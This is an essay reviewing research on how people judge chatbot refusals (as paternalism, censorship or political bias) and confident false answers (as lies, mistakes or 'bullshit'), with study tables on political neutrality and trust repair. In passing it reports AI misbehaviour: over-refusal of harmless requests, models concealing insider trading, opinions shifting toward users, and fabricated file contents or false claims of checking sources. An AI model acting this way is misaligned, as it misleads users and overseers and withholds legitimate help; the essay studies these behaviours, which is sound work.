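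Nahar and colleagues came closest to asking about causes. At the end, participants rated statements about AI refusals in general, including "I see it as a sign of failure when AI systems refuse to answer" and a similar one that called refusal a sign of integrity. Both averaged almost exactly 3, the middle of the scale, and opinions varied widely. If failure is read roughly as a lack of competence, people seem divided over whether a refusal reflects a system's incompetence or its integrity. But the statements weren't about any particular refusal, and participants whose chatbot had never refused rated them too.

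Researchers could ask participants directly why they think a chatbot refused, just as Kwon and colleagues had viewers rank the possible causes of a robot's failure. After each refusal, participants could say whether they thought the chatbot couldn't answer, wouldn't, wasn't allowed to or had misunderstood, and what they would do next.

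## Refusals seen as paternalism, censorship or political bias

Users who think a chatbot could have answered may start to wonder whose interests the refusal served. They tend to make one of three complaints, and each makes a different claim about the cause:

- Paternalism, or "it treats me as a child": the developer limits what adults can ask, supposedly for their own good.
- Censorship, or "it hides information": the system has the information, but somebody doesn't want the public to see it.
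- Political bias, or "it takes a side": the system does for one group, party or country what it refuses to do for another.

A chatbot that refuses everybody equally can still be paternalistic or censored, but a claim of bias requires comparing its refusals. Of the three, paternalism has the least evidence, and most of it comes from interviews. For example, some writers in Qin's study called a refusal "scolding".

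People can make more than one of these complaints about the same refusal. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) reports that women who asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health worried that the chatbots might censor information on abortion and contraception in some states. Participants often made health decisions based only on what a chatbot had told them, so an omission could harm them. Their worry was hypothetical but reasonable, because developers generally restrict illegal advice and it is unclear how they apply this to abortion in states that have made it a crime.

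### How users infer a motive

Users rarely see a developer's rules, so they look for clues in what the chatbot does elsewhere.

| What the user notices | Why it suggests a motive | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot praises one politician but won't praise another | The two tasks are equally easy | Chance, or a filter that reacts to one of the names |
| A reworded request works | The chatbot could have helped the first time | It misunderstood the first wording |
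| Another company's chatbot answers | This company made a different choice | The other product has better information |
| The company's owner has a stake in the subject | The refusal suits the owner | The owner had no part in it |

Chance alone can make a model look politically biased, because language models choose their words partly at random and may refuse a request once but fulfil it the next time. Suppose a model refuses to write a poem praising a politician 30% of the time, whatever the politician's party. A user who asks for one poem about a Democrat and one about a Republican has a 2 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 42%, chance of getting exactly one refusal. The model will seem to favour Democrats to half of the users who get this result, and Republicans to the other half. These users are probably also the most likely to post a screenshot. If a user instead makes each request five times in separate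 conversations, the chance that the model refuses every poem about one politician and none about the other is below one in a thousand.

*MillStone* (2025), a test of models' stances on disputed issues, compared chatbots by asking them each question many times. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 declined to take a position on American socialism in 76.7% of its replies and on reparations for slavery in 74.4%. The other models declined 0.2% of the time on average across the issues. The researchers suspect that Anthropic trained Opus 4 to do this, which is a reasonable guess when models of similar ability behave so differently.

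The wording of a refusal can also hint at where it came from. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) separates refusals that the model composes itself from error messages and canned replies, which it assumes come from a moderation rule. It finds canned replies by looking for identical answers to clearly different questions, a check any user could make. But identical wording can mislead, because a model can learn a stock sentence in training, as GPT-4o apparently did.

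Knowing who owns the company changes the user's prior in Bayes' rule, meaning how likely each cause of a refusal seems beforehand. It isn't evidence about a particular refusal, but it can still point in the right direction. In a 2026 Washington Post test described by The Decoder, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, gave only right-leaning arguments on trans rights. This matched Musk's public position, although Grok leaned left on many other topics.

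### Who sees political bias

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) asked 10,007 Americans to judge the slant of anonymous answers from 24 models on 30 political topics, and collected 180,126 judgments (Polarization Research Lab, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 2025). On 18 of the 30 topics, Republicans and Democrats both saw nearly all the models as left-leaning (Harrison, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, 2025). Republicans saw this slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw a weaker one in those of seven. Raters saw OpenAI's models as the most slanted, with four times the slant of Google's, which they saw as the least slanted. They saw xAI's models as the second most slanted, although the company promotes them as unbiased.

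These ratings measure how answers look, not what caused them. The researchers told Fox Business that they had not tried to assess the companies' motives (*AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*). People can find an answer slanted without believing that anyone slanted it on purpose.

In a June 2026 poll of 2,585 people, reported in Beecher Local's *Poll* (2026), 57% of voters trusted AI "not very much" or "not at all" to give accurate and unbiased information about politics. The question combined accuracy with bias, so the 57% could include voters who think chatbots are inaccurate but not partisan.

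### Whether declining makes a chatbot look neutral

Developers might hope to avoid charges of bias by having their chatbots decline political questions, but there doesn't seem to be an experiment that varied whether a chatbot declined such questions and then asked people about its bias. Zheng and colleagues asked participants which requests chatbots should refuse. The options covered offensive language, dangerous or sensitive topics, privacy and false information, but not political opinions.

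The closest evidence is about answers that avoid taking a side. When Westwood, Grimmer and Hall instructed models to be neutral, the answers used more words such as "complex" and "balance", and people found them less biased and trusted them more. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 7,434 Americans rated answers on 20 disputed issues. On an approval scale from 0 to 1, answers with one paragraph for each side scored 0.68 among people on the more conservative side of an issue and 0.69 among those on the more liberal side.

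A refusal gives neither side's arguments, so it may not do as well as a balanced answer. Stray and colleagues point out that a refusal can be free of slant and still win little approval, though they did not test one. Participants' comments support this point, as they praised one-sided answers more often than the models' usual answers for engaging with controversial topics instead of refusing. Some people also prefer an answer that takes their side to a balanced one. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for one that argued their side.

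Declining a political question probably makes a single reply look less partisan but annoys the person who asked. The risk of seeming biased grows when users compare replies, because people may look for a pattern if a chatbot declines only some political questions.

### Gemini's images and election answers

Google added image generation to its Gemini chatbot in early 2024 and switched off pictures of people about three weeks later. Gizmodo (2024) reported that Gemini had drawn Black Vikings and Black Nazi soldiers and seemed to refuse requests for pictures of white people. According to Maginative's *Google Apologizes and Explains What Went Wrong with Gemini's Embarassing Image Generation*, some critics said Google's culture had a "pro-diversity bias", while others saw a well-meant attempt at variety that had gone wrong.

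In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Google senior vice president Raghavan (2024) wrote that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range made no sense. He wrote that the model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and wrongly treated harmless requests as sensitive. He denied that Google wanted Gemini to refuse pictures of any particular group, and gave "a white veterinarian with a dog" as an example of a request that should work.

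If Google's explanation is right, the critics were partly correct. The strange images of Vikings came from a preference that Google deliberately built in, while the refusals happened because the model misread requests as sensitive. But outsiders couldn't check this explanation, and accidental refusals can still be unequal. If the model made this mistake more often with requests for white people than with requests for other groups, white users had a fair complaint about the result, whatever Google intended.

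From March 2024, Gemini responded to questions about that year's elections by saying that it was still learning how to answer and suggesting Google Search. The reply sounded like an admission of inability, but it came from a deliberate restriction that Google described as a precaution. Even so, the restriction partly reflected doubts about the model's reliability. Raghavan had already recommended Google Search for current events and "hot-button topics", saying that Gemini might get them wrong.

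There is plenty of evidence of anger over the images but little about how users interpreted the election replies. Their interpretations may have depended on the language they used. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, cites research by Urman and Makhortykh in which Google's chatbot refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian but only 19% in English. A Russian speaker who knew both figures could reasonably suspect censorship. The figures don't show whether Google chose to be stricter in Russian or its filter worked differently in the two languages.

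### DeepSeek and Chinese politics

The suspicion of censorship is much better founded for DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model attracted worldwide attention in January 2025. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, asking each question in 100 separate conversations. When they asked in Chinese, DeepSeek refused about 36% of the time and GPT-4o never did. The other Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time, and no American model exceeded 2.8%.

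Pan and Xu considered causes of Chinese models' refusals other than government rules. The models might lack the facts because censors have removed them from the Chinese internet, and so from the training data. In that case they should refuse much less in English. They did refuse less, but the difference between languages was far smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. Chinese models might also be technically weaker, but then they should refuse about as often on less sensitive questions as on sensitive ones. They refused far less often on 30 less sensitive questions.

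Chinese law gives developers an obvious motive for these refusals. Rules from 2023 require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that endangers national unity. Public chatbots need approval from a government regulator, which audits them and can shut down companies that don't comply. Pan and Xu caution that their comparison can't prove that these rules caused the refusals. Even so, users have good reason to conclude that DeepSeek isn't allowed to discuss certain subjects.

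Users can also mistake censorship for ignorance. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons. A user who had never heard of Liu would have no reason to doubt this, and one who had might think the model was just bad at facts. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. Pan and Xu count inaccurate answers as a sign of censorship, though some must be ordinary errors, since the American models made them too.

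*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* shows that DeepSeek's interface for programmers sometimes gave no explanation beyond the error "Content Exists Risk". The message suggests that a filter intervened, but doesn't identify whose rule the filter was enforcing. Refusals also depend on how a model was trained. *R1dacted* (2025) tested DeepSeek's earlier V3 model on 10,030 prompts that tended to trigger censorship in R1, and V3 censored only about 13% of them. Users can therefore form quite different impressions of two models from the same company that are subject to the same law.

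Critics outside China have accused DeepSeek of following the Chinese government's rules on guiding public opinion. Yet in the study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, Americans rated DeepSeek's answers as neutral on average. The study's questions covered American topics such as school vouchers and the death penalty, on which the Chinese government has little reason to interfere. Users who never ask about Chinese politics could easily think DeepSeek less biased than its American rivals.

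### The American order on "woke AI"

President Trump's July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), cites a refusal as evidence of ideology. One of its examples is an unnamed model that refused to produce images celebrating the achievements of white people but fulfilled the same request for other races. The order allows federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. A company that loses a contract for breaking these principles must pay to remove its model. The order does not restrict which chatbots the public can use.

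The neutrality principle depends partly on intent. Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them. A deliberate rule against praising one group would break this principle, but a filter that accidentally blocked requests to praise that group might not. Neither an agency nor a user can tell which of the two caused a refusal from the refusal alone.

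Vendors can meet the neutrality principle by disclosing documents such as the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) or evaluation results. These disclosures would help users recognise a prohibition, but would reveal less about leanings acquired in training. Hall, in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, objects that the administration has not yet explained how to define or measure ideological bias, or how to avoid sliding into government censorship. A government that buys only models it considers neutral is promoting its own view of neutrality, though the American order is much weaker than China's rules for public chatbots.

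### How developers and outsiders test for even-handedness

Developers now test their own models for political bias. According to Timoneda, OpenAI writes about 500 prompts in five versions with different political slants and grades the answers for bias. Anthropic asks a model to argue opposing positions and publishes even-handedness scores and refusal rates for its own and competitors' models. Stray and colleagues criticise company tests for unclear methods and for leaving out human raters.

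The table combines three independent tests from 2026. One column shows how often a model gave only left-leaning arguments in the Washington Post's test. Another shows how often Timoneda's judges found that a model gave no view of its own on whether abortion should be legal. The last two show how much approval each developer's standard answers received in the study by Stray and colleagues.

| Developer | Only left-leaning arguments | No view of its own on abortion | Approval, conservative side | Approval, liberal side |
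|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 80% | 7% | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Anthropic | 43% | 92% | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| xAI | 40% | 85% | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Google | 7% | 100% | 0.62 | 0.69 |

The first two tests used the same OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI models but different Google models. The Post tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Timoneda tested Gemma, which Google lets others download and run. The questions also differed, so the columns don't measure the same thing. Google's models rarely took a side in either test, but their standard answers were still more popular with liberals. Answers from all the other companies except xAI had a similar tilt. Digital Trends reports that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all responded to the Post's findings by saying they aim for neutrality.

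Timoneda counts an answer that sets out both sides without choosing as a refusal, so the 92% refusal rate for Anthropic's Claude doesn't mean that it declined to discuss abortion. The models could give opinions, as all six did on whether pineapple belongs on pizza, but their opinions moved towards the user's. A chatbot that says it has no personal views on abortion may therefore be more accurate than its opinions on pizza suggest.

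In the experiment's 7,500 scripted conversations, the "user" asked the question and pressed twice for a direct answer, usually after revealing a view. On abortion, Claude gave a view in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and only 3% of its answers to everyone else. Mistral's model declined more often the more conservative the user was. On Catalan independence, Claude treated all users about the same. Timoneda points out that such differences appear only when conversations are compared, so a user whose question the chatbot declines can't know that it answered someone else.

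## Confident errors judged as lies or as mistakes

When a chatbot refuses, the user at least knows that an answer is missing. If it confidently gives a false answer, the user may notice only later, for example on arriving at a closed museum. The user then has to decide whether the chatbot made a mistake or misled them on purpose. That judgment determines whether the error counts against the system's competence or its integrity.

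### What makes a false statement a lie

Most philosophers define lying as saying what one believes to be false, usually in order to deceive. *Can a Robot Lie?* (Kneer, 2021) lists three features of a typical lie: the statement is false, the speaker believes it is false, and the speaker intends to deceive. In 1981, Coleman and Kay asked ordinary people to judge all eight combinations of these features. The speaker's belief affected their judgments most, and the falsity of the statement affected them least. When a speaker said something they believed was false in order to deceive, 70% of participants called it a lie even though the statement was true.

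Philosophers disagree about whether lying requires the third feature, an intention to deceive. In one of Kneer's examples, Sally leaves the office party with Sue and says she is going home and will drop Sue off on the way. Everyone knows they are having an affair, and Sally knows that they know, so she can hardly expect to deceive anyone. Most people still call such statements lies. Gaszczyk and Krogulska (2024), in *Lying by explaining*, describe the view that a lie needs no intention to deceive as widely accepted. In their three experiments, however, ordinary people distinguished false explanations meant to deceive from those that were not.

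### Whether a chatbot can believe or intend anything

A chatbot's answer can be false, but it is much less clear whether a chatbot can have a belief or an aim. Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells a user that a museum is open on Mondays. It may have repeated an outdated web page, which looks like a mistake. It may have had no information and produced a plausible answer. Or it may have had the right opening hours and given the wrong ones because its operator told it to attract visitors. The user would read the same sentence in all three cases.

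In *New sources of inaccuracy?*, Shao (2025) argues that hallucinations come from systems that predict the next likely word and have no beliefs or intent to deceive. In one example, Google's AI Overview presented as fact an April Fool's joke about microscopic bees powering computers.

Researchers who test models for honesty need a proxy for belief. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) treats an answer as the model's belief if the model gives it consistently. It counts a statement as a lie if the statement differs from that belief and the model intends the listener to accept it. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't settle whether models believe things as people do. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) discusses a further difficulty, which is that a model can role-play characters with very different beliefs.

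Intent needs a substitute too. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) supplies it through the model's instructions, for example by telling the model to act as a salesperson who must sell a product at any cost. It then defines

P(lying) = 1 − P(truth | lying intent),

which is the chance that a model given such instructions fails to tell the truth. This keeps lying apart from hallucination, where the model has no such instructions. But a customer deceived by this salesperson could reasonably say that the shop had lied, since the shop wrote the instructions.

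"Mistake" isn't always the right word either. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) describes research in which models concealed insider trading and kept concealing it when someone else asked them to disclose it. *Did you lie?* (2026) counts a contradiction between a model's written reasoning and its final answer as evidence of a lie.

### A receptionist who knows better

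Kneer tested how people judge a machine when they know what it believes. The 333 participants, all in the United States, read a story about Ken, a hotel receptionist. A guest asks to speak to the manager, Mary. Ken thinks Mary is in her office and doesn't want to be disturbed, so he says she is not in the hotel. Some participants read that Ken was an experienced employee and others that he was an advanced robot that could make its own decisions. In half of the stories Mary was in her office. In the other half she had gone out without Ken knowing, so his statement was true by accident.

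Each participant read one version and answered yes or no to the questions in the table. The percentages in the last two rows follow from the coefficients of Kneer's regressions.

| Question | Human, false statement | Robot, false statement | Human, accidentally true | Robot, accidentally true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did Ken lie? | 92% | 92% | 75% | 64% |
| Did Ken intend to deceive the guest? | 83% | 85% | 97% | 78% |
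| Did Ken actually deceive the guest? | 98% | 97% | 16% | 18% |

When the statement was false, people called the robot a liar as readily as they did the human. When it was accidentally true, they were less sure that the robot had meant to deceive, but most still said that it had lied. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants blamed Ken more when his statement was false, and the ratings for the robot and the human did not differ reliably. This is a much harsher judgment than van der Woerdt and Haselager found for robots that dropped or threw things.

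The story makes the judgment easy, however, because it states what Ken knew and thought, which chatbot users aren't told. Kneer's results show that people will call a machine's statement a lie once they accept that the machine knew better, but not how often they would decide on their own that it did. The study also used only this scenario, in which Ken had an understandable motive.

For the false statements, roughly 10% more participants said Ken had lied than said he had intended to deceive. According to Kneer, a reviewer suggested that these people saw an "indifferent lie", told without caring whether it deceived the guest. They may also have used "lie" loosely for any statement the speaker knows is false.

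### Judging chatbots that are wrong

Experiments with chatbots have mostly measured whether people believe false answers or like them. Nahar and colleagues found that people can be more satisfied with a hallucination than with a refusal. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) also asked participants to rate how mistaken and how deceptive their adviser had been.

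In the third of their four experiments, 420 students first answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability. An AI assistant then advised them on five of the questions. On the first four, it argued for the right answer with some students and the wrong answer with others. On the fifth, it argued for the wrong answer with everyone. Some students had a conversation with the assistant, while others saw only a one-line hint that gave "the correct answer". Half of the groups learned the real answer after each question.

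Students who learned the real answers rated the assistant that was always wrong as both more mistaken and more deceptive than the one that had been right four times. They did so even when it had given only one-line hints, which contain no misleading argument, so the false answers alone seem to have been enough to make it look deceptive.

But five wrong answers out of five are also evidence of intent. An assistant guessing between two options would have only a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five wrong, so a student could reasonably suspect that it knew the right answers and avoided them. The student would have been nearly right, because the researchers had instructed the model to argue for the wrong answers. The consent form also mentioned that the experiments involved some deception. A single error by a chatbot is much weaker grounds for suspicion.

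Students who never learned the real answers showed a different pattern. After conversations, their ratings of how deceptive the assistant was still depended on whether it had been right, but their ratings of how mistaken it was did not. Some of its arguments for wrong answers may have seemed evasive or forced. If so, that didn't protect the students, since the assistant that was always wrong still persuaded 48% of them on the last question.

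People can also call information deceptive without accusing anyone of lying. *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems* surveyed 220 people about false or misleading information from ChatGPT. The "deceptive" information they had met most often was over-simplified and outdated answers. Neither kind suggests a motive, and the label came from the researchers, who count false or misleading output as deceptive behaviour whatever its cause. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) asked 162 people to compare chatbots' apologies for errors. Participants saw hallucinations as serious but had no clear preference about how a chatbot should apologise for them, which the researchers attribute to uncertainty.

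### Whether a confident tone makes an error look like a lie

No published experiment appears to have varied how confident a chatbot's false answer sounds and then asked people whether the chatbot had lied. Shao suggests that a fluent, authoritative tone may make hallucinations more believable, but notes that researchers still need to test this. A test of believability would not show whether people call an answer a lie once they learn it is false.

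Existing evidence supports two explanations for why people would call a confident error a lie. They may infer intent, as most of Kneer's participants did, or they may use the word for any false statement that sounded sure, which would fit the ratings of the one-line hints. An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by telling some participants that the chatbot had no information on the subject. People who had inferred that it knew the truth should then stop calling the answer a lie, while people reacting to its tone should continue.

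Confident wording could also affect how people judge intent, because it implies something about what the speaker knows or has done. Someone who wrongly says "I think it opens on Mondays" has made a mistake, but someone who says "I checked, and it opens on Mondays" without having checked has lied about checking, even if they believed the opening hours. A chatbot that claims to have checked a source it never opened makes a false statement about its own actions, which is harder to excuse as a lack of information about the world.

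Research on robots has a related category, superficial state deception, in which a robot gives signs of a capacity or internal state it lacks. Confident wording from a system with no basis for confidence is similar. In an experiment summarised in Neuroscience News' *Robot Deception*, 498 people each read about one of three kinds of robot deception. They rated hidden state deception, in which a robot conceals a capacity or state it has, as the most deceptive and approved of it least. If the same holds for chatbots, people may object more when a chatbot pretends it can't do something than when it pretends to be certain.

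### "Hallucination", "lie" and "bullshit"

Popular accounts trace the use of "hallucination" in AI to a 2015 blog post by a founding member of OpenAI, according to *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026). In image processing, the term meant outputs that were literally false but sometimes useful. The paper argues that experts who keep using such terms, knowing the public will understand them in the human sense, show wilful disregard for the confusion they cause.

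The philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024) that "hallucination" misdescribes how ChatGPT fails. Their Scientific American article, *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, gives the example of Macbeth, who hallucinates a dagger because his normally reliable eyesight has gone wrong. ChatGPT produces true and false statements by the same process of predicting text, so in their view nothing has gone wrong with that process when a statement is false.

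Another objection, from the American research institute Brookings, is that the word lumps together different problems, including missing source material, unclear prompts and manipulated training data. The distinction matters to users because they can fix an unclear prompt but not a fault in the training data.

The word "lie" has the opposite problem, since it implies that the system knew the truth and meant to mislead. Language Log's *AI deception?* criticises a news report for attributing intentions to chatbots without seriously discussing whether they can have any. The report described models as getting better at lying "on purpose".

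Hicks and colleagues prefer the word "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. A liar pays attention to the truth in order to avoid it, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care whether a statement is true. Since ChatGPT can't care, they call everything it produces bullshit, including its true statements. Frankfurt also required that the bullshitter mislead people about what he is doing, a condition quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*. This fits a chatbot that sounds as if it had looked something up when it had only produced plausible text.

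*Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* replies that Frankfurt's concept of bullshit applies only to agents, and a language model isn't one. The objection is reasonable because Frankfurt's bullshitter could care about the truth but doesn't. A thermometer with a stuck needle can't care about the temperature, so people don't call its wrong readings bullshit.

Hicks and colleagues saw little reason to think that a chatbot's output is connected to any internal representation, but newer evidence complicates that view. *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026) used the internal states of agents built on language models to distinguish future honest outcomes from deceptive ones well before the deceptive act. Changing those states made the agents more honest. This suggests that honesty and deception can differ inside the system as well as in its text, though it doesn't show that models care about the truth. Indifference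 may therefore be a better description of a guess about museum hours than of a concealed trade.

Each word also implies a different cause. "Hallucination" suggests a malfunction, which is a form of inability, and "lie" suggests a system unwilling to tell the truth. "Bullshit" suggests that the makers did not design the product to track the truth, which puts more responsibility on them. A developer whose model training rewards guessing would deserve that complaint.

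### "Lie" as a warning

In *We need to tell people ChatGPT will lie to them*, the software developer Willison (2023) defends the word "lie" on practical grounds. He agrees that language models have no intentions or opinions and that people should avoid treating them as human. But he thinks science fiction has taught people to expect an all-knowing computer that can't lie, and that the most direct harm from chatbots is that they mislead people who expect this. He considers "ChatGPT will lie to you" short and clear, while an explanation of why "lie", "hallucinate" and "confabulate" are all slightly wrong is accurate but useless as a warning.

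The main reply is that calling these errors lies misplaces responsibility. Hicks and colleagues worry that attributing agency to chatbots may shift blame away from the people who program or use them. Kneer similarly worries that people who blame a robot for a lie may be too lenient toward those who used it to deceive.

Calling an error a lie can also mislead users about what to do next. Someone who thinks a person is lying may press for the truth, because a liar knows it. Pressing a chatbot that lacks the information may only produce more made-up answers, as when the programming assistant invented the contents of a file after repeated requests. Willison's warning works best for people who respond by checking the answer elsewhere.

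Blame also depends on more than whether an answer was a lie. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, covers four factors for each party: whether it contributed to the harm, did so intentionally, should have prevented it, and could have prevented it with reasonable effort. Shao mentions that Air Canada's chatbot misled a customer about bereavement fares, which had legal consequences for the airline. One can argue that the airline should have checked what its chatbot told customers without showing that either the chatbot or the airline intended to mislead them.

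### Whether the wording changes whom people blame

The closest test of this worry varied the grammar of a story rather than comparing the words "lie" and "hallucination". In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, Petersen and Almor (2025) gave 122 students a story about Dr. A.I., a program whose dangerous advice put several people in hospital and killed one. In one version, the program "tried" to give accurate advice and "made an error". The other version described the program as a tool designed by the company, and the advice as something the program generated. The students rated each party's responsibility from 1 to 100.

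| Responsibility of | Program described as an agent | Program described as a tool |
|---|---|---|
| The company | 72 | 69 |
| The AI | 50 | 49 |
| The patients | 43 | 42 |

The average responsibility ratings hardly differ between the wordings, and the company's is slightly higher when the program is described as an agent, the opposite of what critics of such language fear. Petersen and Almor nevertheless report that the agent wording reduced the responsibility students assigned to the company. Their regression lets the effect of wording vary with a student's experience of AI, so that result is not an average over all the students. They also found that the agent wording led students with little experience of AI to hold the program more responsible (p = 0.032). The ratings were very unevenly distributed, which makes averages a poor summary, but the effects are small at best.

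*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) found that humanlike descriptions of AI had little or no immediate effect on readers' views. A text warning about AI's dangers had a substantial effect, and its readers then used more humanlike language. This partly supports Willison, since the warning affected readers more than humanlike wording did. It also suggests that people may come to talk about AI as if it were human even if the warning avoids such language.

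How people judge an AI's error may depend more on their beliefs about its mind than on a single word such as "lie". *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) reports three studies in which people who saw an AI as having a humanlike mind were more likely to blame it for wrongdoing. A warning that a chatbot lies could increase blame if it convinces people that the chatbot has intentions, though Joo did not test this.

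Many people blame a human rather than the AI. In *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025), participants often faulted the programmer, or the user for continuing a conversation they could have left. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) tested manipulative chatbot designs. When the model hid its reasoning, 13 participants held the model responsible, 11 the company and 2 the user. Earlier research on manipulative websites found that users overwhelmingly blamed the company. Some participants in the chatbot study thought companies used disclaimers, such as a notice that the system may give wrong answers, to deflect blame.

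## How the inferred cause changes trust, and what repairs it

Someone who has made a mistake seems to need a different way of regaining trust from someone who has lied. Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004) tested this for trust between people in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, where 200 students played a manager hiring a tax accountant.

In a filmed interview, a recruiter mentioned hearing that a job applicant had once filed a tax return that understated a client's income. Some participants heard that she had not known the tax rules well enough, and others heard that she had done it on purpose. The applicant then either apologised and said it would not happen again, or denied it and blamed the accusation on office politics.

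An apology generally worked better when the applicant was accused of ignorance, and a denial worked better when she was accused of dishonesty. This pattern appeared in ratings of her integrity, in participants' willingness to hire her and in the responsibilities they would give her, but not in ratings of her competence or in a general measure of willingness to take risks with her.

### Why one dishonest act counts for so much

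Kim and colleagues explain the difference by how people weigh a single act as evidence. Most people assume that a skilled person sometimes does badly, perhaps through lack of interest, but that an unskilled person can't do well, so they treat one success as strong evidence of skill and one failure as weak evidence against it. With honesty, they assume that a dishonest person often behaves honestly when it benefits them but that an honest person never cheats, so they treat one dishonest act as strong evidence of a dishonest character.

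An apology admits the act and promises to do better. After a failure of skill, the admission does little further harm to trust, and people can believe the promise. But admitting a deliberate deception confirms that the deceiver was dishonest, and promising to be honest in future doesn't change that judgment.

Bayes' rule shows how large the difference can be. The numbers in this example are invented.

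| | Is the accountant skilled? | Is the accountant honest? |
|---|---|---|
| Probability beforehand | 90% | 90% |
| Chance of a bad return if yes | 5% | 0.1% |
| Chance of a bad return if no | 30% | 10% |
| Probability after one bad return | 60% | 8% |
| Probability after five good returns since then | 87% | 13% |

A bad return is six times as likely from an unskilled accountant as from a skilled one, but a hundred times as likely from a dishonest accountant as from an honest one. Five good returns nearly restore the manager's belief in the accountant's skill, but they do little to restore belief in the accountant's honesty, because a dishonest accountant would usually file good returns too.

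The figures for skill may not apply to machines. People may assume that software that fails once will fail the same way again, in which case a single failure would reveal more about a machine's ability than about a person's. *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which trust fell more steeply after errors by machine-like agents than after errors by humans, perhaps because people expect machines to be perfect, but it adds that newer findings conflict with this.

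Denial does not always help people accused of dishonesty either. *Sorry, It Was My Fault* (Zhang, 2021) describes a study in which eBay buyers found a plain apology more believable than a denial for both kinds of offence, and a study of a privacy breach in which apology also did better throughout. In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues found that the better response depended on evidence of guilt. When participants learned that the applicant was guilty, an apology had repaired trust better than a denial, but when they learned she was innocent, the denial had done better.

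### A robot that breaks its promise

In *I Don't Believe You*, Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati (2019) adapted Kim's design for a robot. Each of 82 people played ten one-minute rounds of a tablet game against Echo, a NAO robot, with both players shooting asteroids for points. Before the third round, Echo promised not to immobilise the participant's spaceship, but during that round it immobilised the ship for 15 seconds.

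Echo immediately exclaimed either "Oh no! I hit the wrong button!" or "Yes! You're immobilized!" After the round, it either apologised or denied pushing the button. Participants suffered the same harm, but its apparent cause and Echo's response varied.

The experiment measured behaviour as well as opinion. In rounds 4, 6 and 9, participants could either blast every asteroid on the screen or immobilise Echo. Blasting earned them about 90 points on average and immobilising about 58, so taking revenge meant giving up points, although it also kept Echo from scoring. At the first opportunity, participants were more likely to immobilise Echo if it had cheered than if it had claimed to have pressed the wrong button, and more likely if it had denied the act than if it had apologised.

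In the trust questionnaire after the game, by contrast, the better response depended on the apparent cause. Zhang reads this result as confirming Kim's pattern, in which denial works better after a deliberate breach. Yet in the game itself, denying a deliberate breach did not prevent retaliation against Echo. Timing may be one reason for the difference, because participants took their first revenge one round after the offence but filled in the questionnaire after Echo had passed up a chance to immobilise them again.

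Echo's denial was also plainly false, since the participant had just watched it happen and, in some cases, heard the robot cheer. Kim's applicant, by contrast, was denying a rumour. The retaliation against Echo therefore fits Kim's second experiment, in which denial backfired once the evidence showed guilt. A chatbot is usually in Echo's position, because its wrong answer is still on the screen when the user complains.

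### A weak sensor or a deliberate risk

Echo could have kept its promise in every version of the game, so the experiment compares an accident with a deliberate act. Kox and colleagues come closer to comparing inability with unwillingness. Their 44 participants, nearly all Dutch students, carried out two virtual military missions, following either a human soldier or a four-legged robot that could detect explosives. A hidden experimenter controlled the robot.

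In each mission, an explosion went off a few metres ahead of the participant, and the partner later acknowledged having put the participant in danger. In one mission, it said it had failed to advise the participant correctly because its sensor "was too weak to detect the explosive." In the other, it said it had recommended the quickest route because they were losing time.

Participants rated their partner's ability, integrity and benevolence (concern for the other person's welfare). The table gives the robot's average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

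| Rating and explanation | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability, weak sensor | 4.1 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| Ability, chose the fast route | 4.3 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Benevolence, weak sensor | 3.7 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Benevolence, chose the fast route | 4.1 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| Integrity, weak sensor | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Integrity, chose the fast route | 4.2 | 3.1 | 3.1 |

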